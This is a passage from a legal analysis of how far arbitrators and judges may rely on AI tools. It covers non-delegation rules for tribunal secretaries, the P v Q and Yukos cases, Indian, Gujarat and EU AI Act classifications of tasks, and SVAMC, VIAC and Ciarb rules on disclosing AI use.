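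A French domestic contract therefore can't make a chatbot the arbitrator. But a human who signs whatever a chatbot produces is still a natural person, so the rule does little to limit reliance on AI. The losing party would have to argue that the software, not the signatory, was the real arbitrator. Russia unsuccessfully made much the same argument about a human assistant in the *Yukos* case.

### What the ICC lets a secretary do

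Most of the detail in the non-delegation rule comes from disputes about the human helpers arbitrators had long before AI. A tribunal secretary, often a younger lawyer from the chair's own firm, assists the tribunal but may not make its decisions.

The ICC's *Note to Parties and AT* (2026), which accompanies the new ICC Rules, forbids tribunals from delegating their decision-making functions to a secretary under any circumstances. Under the Note, a secretary's memoranda do not release arbitrators from their duty to review the file personally "and/or" draft their decisions themselves. Unfortunately, the "and/or" leaves unclear whether arbitrators must write the decision or may read the file and approve someone else's draft.

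As well as booking hearing rooms, a secretary may research the law, check citations, correct calculation errors and attend the tribunal's deliberations. A secretary may also draft procedural orders and the factual parts of an award, such as the chronology and the summary of each side's position, if the tribunal then reviews them. The ICC's list of permitted tasks does not include legal reasoning. The list only gives examples, but the ICC expects a tribunal that is unsure about a task to ask the ICC Secretariat.

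These permissions come with safeguards. Before appointing a secretary, the tribunal must consult the parties and is expected to send them the candidate's CV and a signed statement of independence. The secretary must be as independent and impartial as an arbitrator and works under the tribunal's "strict and continuous supervision". The tribunal is responsible for the secretary's conduct throughout.

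Other institutions have different rules. The LCIA's rules require the parties to agree expressly to a secretary's appointment and scope of work, according to Pinsent Masons, whereas Hong Kong and Singapore rely more on oversight by the institution. However, the LCIA is more permissive about drafting. Under its guidance, a secretary may prepare the first draft of an award if the parties approve and the tribunal supervises, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

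Practitioners have never agreed on the limits of delegation. In a 2012 survey that Popplewell cites, 95% of respondents supported the use of secretaries, with 68.8% favouring it for legal research, 60.2% for drafting procedural orders, 45.2% for drafting parts of the award and 38.7% for analysing the parties' submissions. In a smaller survey the next year, only 16.5% favoured letting secretaries take part in deliberations. In the White & Case survey more than a decade later, approval of AI likewise fell as the work came closer to the decision.

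### P v Q: asking a secretary for a view

In March 2016 the chair of an LCIA tribunal tried to forward a message from the claimant's lawyers to his secretary, asking for the secretary's "reaction to this latest". He sent the email to a paralegal at the claimant's law firm by mistake.

The claimant asked the LCIA to remove all three arbitrators. The LCIA found no improper delegation but removed the chair over comments he had made at a conference. The claimant then asked the English High Court to remove the other two, relying mainly on time records. The secretary had spent 33 hours and the chair 45 on one ruling on document production, while the other arbitrators had spent 10 and 13.5.

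Popplewell dismissed the application. His test was whether each arbitrator had exercised independent judgement in the decision, with reasonable diligence and after considering both sides' submissions. An arbitrator can do this after hearing another person's opinion, as judges do when they discuss a case with a law clerk. The chair said he had only wanted a status update, and Popplewell saw no reason to doubt him. But even if the chair had asked for the secretary's view on the merits, that would not have shown that he had delegated the decision.

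Popplewell did advise against such requests, because a secretary's opinion may influence the tribunal too much. The safest course is to give the secretary no task that involves expressing a view on the merits. An arbitrator who ignores this advice falls short of best practice, but an English court will not remove her for that alone. Some later accounts omit this distinction. *The Arbitrator's Mandate Is Older Than AI*, on the blog techcred, traces the personal mandate to an earlier Italian case, *Sacheri*, but presents Popplewell's advice as a flat prohibition.

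Several facts made this an easy case. The disputed rulings were procedural, the parties had agreed to the secretary without limiting his tasks, and the LCIA had already rejected the complaint. The chair was also an experienced judge, and Popplewell thought the danger might be greater for arbitrators with no judicial background. An engineer sitting as an arbitrator who asked a secretary or a chatbot who should win the whole case could not count on the same result.

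### Yukos: who wrote the award

In 2014 a tribunal seated in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, partly on the ground that the tribunal's assistant, Mr Valasek, had acted as an unappointed fourth arbitrator.

Puertas and Álvarez report in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries* that Valasek billed 2,625 hours in the second phase of the case, while the arbitrators averaged 1,661. Russia argued that he could not have spent that time on administration, because two secretaries had billed another 5,232 hours for that work. Russia also hired two linguists to compare the awards with earlier writing by Valasek and the arbitrators. Both were more than 95% certain that Valasek had written a large share of the chapters on preliminary objections, liability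 and damages. One put his share at 60 to 70% at least, and the other at 41% at least.

The Hague Court of Appeal was willing to assume in 2020 that Valasek, the tribunal's assistant, had written substantial parts of the awards, and it still rejected the complaint. Linguists can identify the probable author of a passage, but they can't tell whether he wrote it on his own authority or on the arbitrators' instructions. The court knew of no unwritten rule against an assistant drafting parts of an award. It would have considered it a serious breach if the tribunal had left the substantive decisions to Valasek or given him final responsibility for part of the text. Russia had not even argued that the arbitrators accepted his drafts uncritically. The court agreed that they should have told the parties more about his role, but did not think this failure was serious enough to annul the awards.

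It is hard to see how Russia could have proved more. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, had refused to give a rough breakdown of Valasek's work because the tribunal's deliberations were confidential. The Court of Appeal drew no inference from the refusal. Puertas and Álvarez reasonably object that a general description of an assistant's tasks need not reveal deliberations. A party that suspects an arbitrator of letting AI write the award would have the same difficulty proving it, unless the text contains something as obvious as the invented authorities in the Québec case.

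The Court of Appeal's reasoning is also weaker authority than the size of the case suggests, because the highest Dutch court never explained how much of an award an assistant may write. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed the complaint about Valasek without giving reasons, as Dutch law allows when a complaint raises no question that matters for the development of the law. It quashed the Court of Appeal's judgments on a separate point about alleged fraud and sent the case to Amsterdam. Russia lost there too, and the awards survived when the Supreme Court rejected its final appeal in October 2025 (AP, 2025).

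A tribunal could therefore go beyond the ICC's list, have an assistant draft its legal reasoning and still have a valid award in the Netherlands. The non-delegation principle is close to absolute, but a court will rarely find that an arbitrator has broken it, because she only has to have made the decision her own and she holds most of the evidence of whether she did.

### What the AI texts would forbid

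The drafters of the AI texts took over this principle but worded it differently:

| Text | Limit on AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMC, Guideline 6 | No delegation of "any part of their personal mandate" | What the mandate includes |
| England and Wales | AI must not determine the outcome, and the reasoning stays with the judge | How far an AI's view may influence her |
| Philippines | AI may not be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of an outcome | AI output as a secondary basis |
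| Ciarb, paragraph 8.2 | Arbitrators should not relinquish their decision-making powers | Tasks that could not influence a decision |

SVAMC's wording looks the strictest, but the phrase "personal mandate" was already familiar from guidance on secretaries. A 2014 guide from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration told arbitrators not to delegate any part of their "personal mandate" to any other person, but it also allowed secretaries to draft appropriate parts of the award. The guide evidently did not treat all drafting as part of the mandate. SVAMC's ban on replacing the arbitrator's independent analysis is more informative, because it specifies the work arbitrators have to do themselves.

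SVAMC's draft also applied the rule particularly to the arbitrator's decision-making "function", as the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Guidelines and Considerations for Arbitrators* (2024) shows, but the final text uses "process". The change could matter in an English court because Popplewell relied on the difference in *P v Q*, reasoning that a secretary can take part in the process while the arbitrator keeps the function. Read literally, the final guideline would rule out help that *P v Q* allows, though SVAMC may not have intended this.

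The Philippine test concerns how much weight the AI output carried. The Daily Tribune reports that the Supreme Court's framework also requires the human decision-maker to form the legal reasoning and final conclusions independently. Because the test uses the word "primary", a judge could fail it without ever asking AI for an opinion. If she reads only an AI summary of a long file, the summary is arguably the main basis of her judgment, even though she weighed the arguments herself.

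All four texts forbid a judge who cannot choose between two parties from asking a chatbot who should win and adopting its answer. They seem to differ on whether a judge who has already reached a view may ask the chatbot if it agrees. The Philippine wording seems to allow this, since the answer is at most a secondary basis for her decision. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) suggests treating AI output as "non-definitive confirmation", which is close to what she is doing. SVAMC's guideline permits it if she has really done her own analysis. Ciarb's guideline is the hardest to reconcile with it, because it advises arbitrators not to delegate legal analysis to AI where the result could influence a decision, and she would have no reason to seek a second opinion that could not influence hers.

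The texts differ most over an arbitrator who decides the case herself and then has AI write the reasons. Rodríguez sees no obvious breach if the arbitrator gives the tool an outline and supervises the draft, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Court of Appeal's approach in *Yukos* supports this view. The English and Philippine texts make this harder for judges because they protect the reasoning as well as the result. People often discover that a decision is wrong when they try to write out the reasons, so a judge who leaves the writing to AI may miss the error.

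### Software compared with a secretary

Rodríguez and others apply the rules on tribunal secretaries to AI, but a secretary is a person who owes the parties independence and confidentiality. An arbitrator can ask him why his draft leaves out a witness, and he can tell her. A language model can also generate an explanation, but it may not describe how the model produced the draft. The parties know the secretary's name and can object to him, and the tribunal can exclude him if they lose trust in him. In *P v Q*, the arbitrators excluded the secretary when they reviewed the disputed rulings under a new chair. An arbitrator can stop using a piece of software, but the software never owed anyone a duty. Aceris Law adds that the arbitrator may know little about the software's sources or what happens to the documents she uploads.

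These differences matter less in practice than one might expect. The parties in *Yukos* knew who Valasek was and still could not find out what he had done. The ICC holds the tribunal responsible for its secretary's conduct, so the parties' complaint is against the arbitrators. The same is true when the tribunal uses an AI tool instead of a secretary.

The Kluwer Arbitration Blog essay on the ICC Rules replies more directly to the objection. It accepts that AI is not a secretary but argues that the rules depend on which task the arbitrator hands over, not on who or what receives it. On this reading, an arbitrator may give any helper supporting tasks such as research, but not the decision itself.

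This is convincing for the prohibition. If an arbitrator may not leave the decision to a qualified lawyer whom the parties have vetted, she can hardly leave it to a program they have not vetted. It is less convincing for the permissions, because the ICC lets a secretary summarise the evidence only after the tribunal has consulted the parties and confirmed the secretary's independence. The essay partly allows for this by proposing that an arbitrator who uses AI to write summaries or legal memoranda should tell the parties, check every output against its source and still review the file herself.

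None of those conditions deals with independence. A lawyer who worked for one of the parties could not serve as secretary in an ICC case, but the ICC's rules on secretaries do not stop a tribunal from using an AI tool made by one of the parties.

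## Which tasks may be given to AI

If the non-delegation rule depends on the task, an arbitrator needs to know which tasks only support the decision and which are part of it. Several texts now try to classify tasks this way. Almost all allow AI transcription but not an AI verdict, and they differ on most tasks in between.

### Three tiers and one test

The Kluwer Arbitration Blog essay on the ICC Rules proposes three tiers of tasks. Arbitrators could use AI freely for "mechanical" tasks, which are search, transcription, translation, formatting and checking a citation against a real database. On conditions adapted from the rules on secretaries, they could also use it for "generative-assistive" tasks, such as summarising the record, drafting a chronology and writing a memorandum on the law. Even if both parties agreed, they could never use it for "decisional" tasks, which are weighing evidence,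 evaluating arguments and producing the reasoning.

The tiers depend on whether a tool composes statements that can enter the award. A search tool directs the arbitrator to page 412 of the file, but if a summary contains the sentence "The buyer complained in March", she may copy it into the award without opening that page. This test applies to each output rather than to the product as a whole, because a modern research tool can answer one query with both a list of cases and a paragraph explaining them.

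This test is practical and identifies a real danger, but it fits some of the mechanical tasks badly. A translation consists entirely of newly composed sentences, and a tribunal may well quote it in the award. If the case depends on one verb in a contract, the translation of that verb could decide it. Search, by contrast, composes nothing, but the arbitrator may never see a document that it missed. Ciarb similarly warns that arbitrators who use AI for factual analysis might consider only the exhibits the tool selected.

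The test also can't distinguish assisting with a decision from making it, because AI composes text in both cases. A legal memorandum usually reaches a conclusion, and the essay allows AI to draft one only if the tribunal then evaluates the law independently. That condition raises the old question of whether the arbitrator exercised her own judgment.

### Ciarb's articles 8.1 and 8.2

Article 8.1 of Ciarb's guideline allows arbitrators to use AI to improve the arbitral process, including the quality of their decisions. Article 8.2 lets them use it to process the parties' information more accurately and efficiently, but advises them to avoid delegating tasks "such as legal analysis, research and interpretation of facts and law" to AI if this could influence a procedural or substantive decision.

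Articles 8.1 and 8.2 are hard to reconcile, because AI can only improve a decision by influencing it. For example, a tool might find a precedent that the arbitrator had missed, leading her to decide the case correctly. It would then have improved her decision, which is the aim of Article 8.1, by influencing it, which Article 8.2 advises against.

Read literally, Article 8.2 leaves very few tasks that an arbitrator may give to AI. She could have it format the award, correct its grammar or number the exhibits. She could probably use it for transcription and translation, as long as the results were accurate. She could not use it for summaries or chronologies, because she reads those to form a view. Even a citation check could influence her decision if it showed that a case did not exist. The article also covers procedural decisions, so she should not ask AI to propose a hearing timetable.

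Ciarb almost certainly did not mean to rule out every use of AI that influences a decision. Article 8.3 of its guideline tells arbitrators to do their own research, with AI-generated information as support, and to guard against "undue influence", so some influence must be acceptable. Article 2.4 treats searching the case documents for evidence as likely to be far less risky than having AI decide an issue, although search results also influence decisions. The long template order even lets a tribunal start using AI in a way that could influence the award, once it has notified the parties and heard their comments.

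A more sensible reading depends on the meaning of "delegating". An arbitrator delegates research if she adopts the tool's answer as her own, but not if she reads the authorities and reaches her own view. This reading fits the rest of the guideline, although it makes the condition about influence almost redundant.

The trouble probably comes from wording that Ciarb's list shares with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the tasks described by that wording, subject to extra requirements, whereas Ciarb advises arbitrators to avoid them.

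Clause 10 of Ciarb's template agreement allows the tribunal to use any AI tool it considers appropriate, if it discloses the use in advance and verifies the output. But the guideline prevails over the agreement, so a losing party could cite Article 8.2 to challenge AI research that clause 10 allowed.

### The Indian lists

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), the draft for courts and public tribunals, lists permitted and prohibited uses separately. The permitted uses include legal research, retrieving precedents, checking citations and summarising documents. Transcription and translation are also permitted if a person checks the result, as is administrative work such as scheduling hearings, finding defects in new filings, anonymising judgments and generating summonses. All of these uses need prior written approval from a judge-led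 committee in each High Court or a new national body at the Supreme Court. Courts may propose other uses, and the approving body must record its reasons for accepting or refusing them.

No authority could relax the list of prohibited uses. AI may not reach a judgment or a finding of fact or law by itself, and it may not adjudicate or sentence without human review. Courts may not use it to score anyone's credibility, flight risk, likelihood of reoffending or eligibility for bail, or to predict how parties and witnesses will behave. A separate regulation prohibits tools that predict the outcome of disputes.

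Drafting the reasons for a judgment is on neither list. The bans cover AI that acts alone or without human review, so a committee could arguably approve a tool that writes whole judgments for judges to revise. The committee might be inclined to do so because the draft creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI and includes a regulation headed "Innovation over Restraint".

The ban on "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI is harder to interpret. It applies wherever the system may materially affect a party's rights, as legal research in a live case usually can. The draft's definition of a black box mentions deep learning, the technique behind large language models, so on that basis the ban would override the permission for AI legal research. But the draft also counts a system as explainable if it can give an understandable account of how it reached its output, and a chatbot will produce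 one on request, whether or not it is accurate. The ban is therefore either much too broad or has almost no effect, depending on which definition a court emphasises.

The High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, released a stricter policy on 4 April 2026, according to Prasad's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (2026). It covers judicial officers and court staff, including those at the court's arbitration centre. The policy, which TaxGuru reproduces, confines AI to the "narrowest conceivable role". Judges may use it for research, for translation and transcription with human checks, and to improve the language of a draft. They may also ask it for a structural outline of a judgment, if they then review and rewrite the outline fully.

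The policy forbids using AI to compose a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". A judge therefore can't justify an AI-written judgment by checking it carefully, though she might under the national draft. She also may not use AI to sort or organise evidence, filter it for relevance or summarise testimony, whereas the national draft treats summarising documents as an ordinary permitted use.

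The ban on summarising testimony is defensible. A judge can look up a citation in a minute or two, but she can find out what a summary of testimony left out only by reading the testimony. The Gujarat policy does allow some summaries, but it requires anyone relying on one to read the original first, which removes much of the time saved.

Gujarat's two lists also contradict each other, much as Ciarb's articles do. The policy permits "any preparatory intellectual work supporting adjudication", including help with interpreting statutes, but bans the use of AI, "directly or indirectly", for any aspect of judicial reasoning or the application of law. Legal research is an indirect use in any ordinary sense. Because the prohibitions override the rest of the policy, on a strict reading judges may not use the research help that it permits elsewhere.

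### The EU's high-risk category

The AI Act, unlike the Ciarb guideline, is binding law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or if they are for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration (Annex III, point 8(a)). The Act allows these systems but imposes requirements, including human oversight, on the companies that provide them and the people who use them.

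Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, a system needs to help with only one of the listed activities to fall under point 8(a). For alternative dispute resolution, the outcome must also have legal effects for the parties, so AI for arbitration is covered but AI for a mediator's non-binding proposal is not. Tools for the parties' own lawyers are also outside point 8(a). The draft names arbitration institutions among the bodies it covers but does not mention individual arbitrators, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers an arbitrator who chooses her own tool in a case that no institution administers.

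Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider offers the system. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by requiring a human to make the final decision. But a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because a judge asks it who should win. Article 25 of the Act might close part of this gap, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act mainly regulates products, whereas the Ciarb and Gujarat texts regulate how adjudicators use them.

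Article 6(3) exempts a system that would otherwise be high-risk if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

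Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, but the European Commission wants it read narrowly. A system that recommends a result or evaluates the particular case does more than preparatory work, and a system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a product into harmless parts. If a system groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one, the Commission's draft classifies the system as a whole, although the grouping alone could be exempt.

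The EU postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first relevant standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new date is fixed even if the remaining standards are not ready. A system already on the market by then generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a stricter rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A company with an AI product for private arbitration therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027.

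The Commission does not appear to have published the final classification guidelines by early December 2026. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog essay expected them by the end of the year, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the AI Act guidelines that the Commission published that day cover separate duties to label AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The examples below could therefore still change, and even the final version will only be the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

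### The tasks in order

The table lists tasks in the order they arise in a case, from the hearing record to the written reasons. Some entries are inferences, because none of the texts names every task.

| Task | Tier in the Kluwer essay | India's draft | Gujarat policy | EU draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and translation | Mechanical | Allowed with human check | Allowed with human check | Transcription not high-risk |
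| Searching the file | Mechanical | Not listed | Forbidden if it sorts or filters evidence | Not high-risk |
| Chronology | Generative-assistive | Probably allowed as summarising | Forbidden if it organises evidence | Not high-risk if it draws no conclusions |
| Summary of submissions | Generative-assistive | Allowed | Apparently forbidden | Probably high-risk if it selects key arguments |
| Legal research | Mechanical or generative-assistive | Allowed | Allowed, but see the conflict above | High-risk if it selects authorities from the facts |
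| Arguments against a tentative view | Probably generative-assistive | Not listed | Probably forbidden | Probably high-risk |
| Who should win | Decisional | Outcome prediction forbidden | Forbidden | High-risk |
| Credibility | Decisional | Scoring forbidden | Forbidden | High-risk |
| Damages | Depends on the judgement involved | Not listed | Probably forbidden | Probably high-risk if it applies law to facts |
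| Drafting the facts | Generative-assistive | Not listed | Forbidden | Probably high-risk |
| Drafting the reasons | Decisional | Not listed | Forbidden | High-risk |

The essay argues that the EU has drawn the same line as its tiers, but the two match only in part. They match for transcription and judgment drafting. However, the EU draft leaves out chronologies, which the essay would allow only on conditions, and puts some legal research in the same category as drafting judgments. The consequences also differ, because the essay would ban decisional uses, while the Act lets a provider sell a high-risk system that meets the requirements.

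Transcription shows how much the EU category depends on a tool's purpose. The European Commission accepts that transcripts can become part of the evidence and that mistakes in them may affect fundamental rights, but it excludes transcription because the tool records speech without analysing it. Searching the file is excluded for a similar reason, but a tool that ranked exhibits by usefulness would be evaluating them.

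A chronology can look equally clerical. Singh and Sharma, writing on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, think a tribunal can use AI to generate a chronology of undisputed facts and adopt it as its own. The limit to undisputed facts matters because, when two documents give different dates for the same event, a tool that picks one instead of listing both has gone beyond organising the evidence and made a finding of fact. Summaries raise this difficulty more often because they can't include everything.

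For legal research, the EU draft does not class searching by keyword or area of law as high-risk, but it does class analysing the facts of a case to choose the relevant precedents as high-risk, without exemption. This distinction is hard to apply because lawyers increasingly search by describing their problem in ordinary language, which AI research tools encourage. The draft exempts a public case-law database that offers natural-language search and summaries of decisions, but does not specify how much of a case a judge may type in before the tool is selecting law based on the facts.

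Asking an AI for arguments against a tentative view may be one of the best ways to improve a decision, but the official lists barely address it. Aceris Law thinks it can help an arbitrator who assesses the arguments independently. The EU draft comes closest with a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and flags factual questions she has not addressed. The draft exempts this tool because it improves completed human work, as long as it does not suggest answers. A judge who asks for counterarguments before drafting has no completed work to improve. A counterargument is also most valuable when it changes her mind, which goes beyond what the Commission means by improvement. If the AI's output includes a decisive point that neither party made, Aceris Law advises putting it to the parties before relying on it.

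The texts place tighter limits on asking AI who should win, but the limits vary. Advisory Opinion 28 of the National Academy of Arbitrators requires both parties' consent before AI assists in any decision-making function, according to Aceris Law. This implies that the parties can consent to some help, which the Kluwer essay rules out. India's draft bars outcome prediction, though a vendor might argue that an opinion on who ought to win is not a prediction. Under the EU Act, a system could recommend a winner if it met the high-risk requirements and a human made the final decision.

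India's draft is clearest about credibility scores, which it forbids for all purposes. But it defines risk scoring as estimating a person's future behaviour, and a witness's truthfulness about past events is not future behaviour. A tool that assessed credibility in prose, without a score, might fall outside this ban, though the judge could not base a finding on it alone. In the EU, automated evaluation of a person's reliability from personal data is profiling, so a credibility tool could never use the exemption.

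None of the lists explicitly mentions damages. Singh and Sharma regard calculating them as arithmetic, but the damages experts in the White & Case survey rejected that view. Each side may be right about part of the work. Applying an agreed interest rate to an agreed sum is arithmetic, but estimating lost profits requires choosing a method and assumptions. Under the EU draft, an expert appointed by a court may count as acting on its behalf, while an expert hired by a party does not. Similar software could therefore be classed as high-risk when used by the first expert but not the second.

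The texts disagree most about drafting. The ICC lets secretaries draft the factual parts of an award, and the Kluwer essay would let AI do so on conditions. Gujarat forbids the use of AI to compose a judgment at all, and the New South Wales guidelines tell judges not to use generative AI to formulate reasons. Most texts place few limits on language editing. The European Commission exempts it if the content stays the same, but two researchers writing in the Deccan Herald cite studies in which language models lost some of the meaning when they improved the wording. In a judgment, a change from "may" to "must" could alter the order, so the judge needs to compare the edited version with the original.

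### A payment dispute

Suppose a supplier claims €400,000 for machine parts, and the buyer refuses to pay because it says they were late and defective. The file runs to 6,000 pages. Consider an arbitrator who follows Ciarb's guideline, an Indian judge under the draft Regulations, and a company that sells a tool for each task to arbitral institutions in the EU.

AI could be asked to find every document that mentions delivery. Ciarb regards this kind of search as fairly low-risk, although the results could influence the decision and so come within the literal words of Article 8.2. India's draft does not list it by name, so the judge would probably need specific approval. The EU draft does not treat it as high-risk.

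An arbitrator might use an AI tool to build a timeline from a delivery note dated 3 March and an email from the buyer's warehouse that puts the delivery on 10 March. If the tool lists both dates, the arbitrator can resolve the conflict herself, which seems consistent with Ciarb's guideline, if not with its literal wording. India's draft probably allows the timeline as a form of summarising, subject to approval and reasonable care in checking it. The EU draft leaves it outside the high-risk category. If the tool gives only 3 March without noting the conflict, it has interpreted the evidence on a central issue. Ciarb would advise against relying on that timeline, India's draft would not let a judge base a finding on it alone, and a product designed to resolve such conflicts would probably be high-risk in the EU.

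An adjudicator might describe the facts of a dispute to an AI tool and ask for cases on whether a buyer who complained three weeks after delivery may withhold payment. Read literally, Ciarb's guideline advises against this, but the more sensible reading allows it if she reads the cases and reaches her own view. An Indian judge may do it with an approved tool if she takes reasonable care to verify the results. In the EU, the tool is high-risk and no exemption applies, because it selects the law by analysing the facts.

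If a supplier's manager says the buyer accepted a later delivery date by telephone and the buyer's manager denies it, asking AI to score their credibility goes against Article 8.2 on any reading. India's draft forbids it absolutely. The EU draft would treat the tool as high-risk and deny it the exemption, but the Act's high-risk rules would not ban it.

**Writing the reasons.** The adjudicator decides that the buyer must pay €370,000, writes half a page of notes and has AI turn them into full reasons. Under a literal reading of Ciarb's test, she could argue that the draft cannot influence her decision because she has already made it. Article 8.2 would then, oddly, restrict the earlier research more than the drafting of the reasons. The argument only works if nothing in the draft could make her reconsider. In India, drafting reasons is on neither list, so the judge would need specific approval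 and would have to make the final decision herself. In the EU, the drafting tool is high-risk because half a page of notes is not a completed judgment. If she had written the full reasons herself and used AI only to correct the language, the editing tool would have been exempt.

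## Transparency: who must disclose what, and when

An adjudicator who is allowed to use AI for a task may still have to tell the parties that they did so. People disagree about this partly because they use "transparency" to mean three different things.

Disclosure means saying that AI was used. An explanation describes how the tool got from its input to its output, and reasons are the adjudicator's own account of why one side won. Suppose a judge asks a chatbot for cases on late delivery, reads the three it finds and relies on them in her judgment. Her reasons may be excellent, and an appeal court can check them against the cases, but they don't reveal that she used a chatbot. A footnote naming the chatbot would disclose that, but it wouldn't explain why the chatbot picked those three cases rather than others.

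Explanations are the hardest of these to provide. SVAMC warned in its 2023 draft that AI tools cannot explain their own algorithms. It suggested choosing tools with explanatory features where practical, but did not expect lawyers to understand them fully. Ciarb adds that the opacity of many tools can make it harder to give truthful reasons. That is true if an arbitrator adopts the tool's conclusion, because she then has to come up with reasons for a result she did not reach. How the tool works matters much less if she has worked out the answer from the evidence herself.

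Guideline 3 in the final version of SVAMC's guidelines aims to help others reproduce and evaluate an AI tool's output. Where disclosure is appropriate, it suggests giving the tool's name, version and settings, a short description of how it was used, and the complete prompt with the answer. Another person could then run the same prompt and compare the answers. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and vendors withdraw old versions, so a different answer a year later would not prove much.

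The Philippine framework for courts makes the judiciary, as an institution, largely responsible for explaining its AI tools. According to Batapa-Sigue (2026), in *Leading Innovation from the Bench*, the judiciary must give the public useful information about how its tools are developed, trained and deployed. Vendors must disclose a tool's logic, limitations and safeguards, and must justify withholding anything as a trade secret. This is more realistic than expecting a trial judge to explain a model she did not build.

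### How SVAMC changed its rule

The draft of SVAMC's Guideline 3 contained no general obligation to disclose, although the Kluwer Arbitration Blog comparison of the draft and final texts describes the change as the end of one. Reviewers of the draft could choose Option A, Option B or neither. Under both options, disclosure "may be appropriate" in some circumstances, and the commentary disclaimed any presumption for or against disclosure and any default duty to disclose.

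Option A listed three factors for deciding whether to disclose: whether AI output would be relied on in place of a primary source, whether the use could materially affect the proceeding, and whether it was non-obvious and unexpected. Option B had a narrower test for parties and experts, which applied when they used AI to prepare a document that someone materially relied on and the use could affect the proceedings or the outcome. Under both options, a party who suspected undisclosed AI use could apply to the tribunal but had to explain why.

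The draft was stricter with arbitrators. Under Option A, arbitrators were to make appropriate disclosure before using AI in a way that "could be perceived as delegating" part of their decision-making function. Option B covered the same situation but let reviewers choose between "should disclose" and "should consider disclosing". The test is odd because Guideline 6 already forbade actual delegation. The rule could only have been useful for work that looks like delegation but isn't, such as having AI write up a decision the arbitrator has already made. The parties would probably want to know about that more than about any other use the arbitrator makes of AI.

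The final Guideline 3 states that disclosure is "not necessary as a general matter". People are to decide case by case, considering the circumstances, due process and any privilege, meaning the right to keep certain legal communications and preparatory work from the other side. The final text omits two considerations listed in the draft, transparency itself and the confidentiality of deliberations, and has no special rule for arbitrators.

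SVAMC made the change after the objections in Paris, but the reaction to the draft was mixed. Freshfields, which took part in the consultation, reports in *AI and Arbitration* that some people saw disclosure as a basic protection of procedural fairness. Others expected long and costly side disputes and thought parties would use the issue to delay cases. The drafters had some sympathy with the second group from the start. In their 2023 commentary, they aimed to let people try AI tools without "undue interference or retaliation" and suggested that more accurate tools might reduce the need for disclosure.

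*California International Arbitration Week 2024* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2024) describes arbitrators who began asking parties to disclose all their use of AI. The parties found this hard because people use search engines and online translators without thinking of them as AI. Honest people would therefore breach a duty to disclose everything by accident.

These are decent arguments against a broad duty on the parties, but they are much weaker when applied to arbitrators. An arbitrator has no client whose strategy she might reveal and no motive to delay her own case. Disclosure could give a losing party something to complain about, which is a real drawback, but the reported objections were mostly about lawyers' work. SVAMC still relaxed the rule for everyone. Freshfields thinks the discretion this gives tribunals is probably appropriate but makes disclosure somewhat unpredictable.

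### Information from outside the record

SVAMC kept a firm duty in Guideline 7. An arbitrator must tell the parties before relying on AI output from outside the case record and, as far as practical, let them comment. Freshfields and the Kluwer Arbitration Blog comparison both describe this guideline as unchanged from the 2023 draft, but the draft did not contain the word "beforehand". Without it, an arbitrator might have relied on the information and told the parties only after making up her mind.

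The duty to disclose depends on where the information came from. Suppose an arbitrator in a dispute about machine parts asks a chatbot how long buyers in that industry usually take to inspect a delivery. The answer is not in the record, so she must put it to the parties before she relies on it. If she asks for a summary of the 6,000 pages they filed, Guideline 7 does not seem to apply, because the content is supposed to come from the record. But a faulty summary can contain a fact that appears nowhere in those pages. If she relied on it, she would not know that it came from outside the record and that she had to disclose it.

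It is also unclear whether an arbitrator must disclose legal research done with AI. In some countries an arbitrator may apply law that neither side cited, and a footnote in the draft preserved that power. If a chatbot finds a genuine precedent, the arbitrator might therefore not have to disclose it in one country but have to invite written comments on it in another. When an AI tool cannot cite sources that the arbitrator can verify independently, Guideline 7 also bars her from assuming that the sources exist or that the tool describes them correctly.

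### Arbitrators under the Vienna and Ciarb texts

The VIAC note lets arbitrators decide whether to disclose their own use of AI. Where they consider it relevant and necessary, they may tell the parties that they plan to use certain AI tools, and may give the tool's name and its intended tasks. If they do, the parties "shall" have an opportunity to comment, but an arbitrator who discloses nothing also complies with the note. The note does not specify what happens if the parties object. It also gives arbitrators discretion over whether to ask for disclosure of AI-produced evidence. Freshfields is referring to this provision when it calls the Vienna approach more liberal than the others.

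Ciarb gives the parties much more control. Article 9.1 encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about "any AI Tool" and let them oppose its use. If the parties disagree about using a tool, the arbitrators should not use it. Even if the parties agree, the arbitrators still have to decide whether using it is a good idea.

It is not quite clear what "disagree" means here. If both parties object, the arbitrators should stop. If only one objects, the parties disagree with each other, so a single objection seems to be enough. That amounts to a veto for each party, but a fragile one, because Article 9.1 only encourages arbitrators to consult the parties, and an arbitrator who doesn't ask won't learn that they disagree. Ciarb uses firmer language in Article 9.2, under which an arbitrator "should" consult the other arbitrators on the tribunal about any AI tool she uses in her work on the case.

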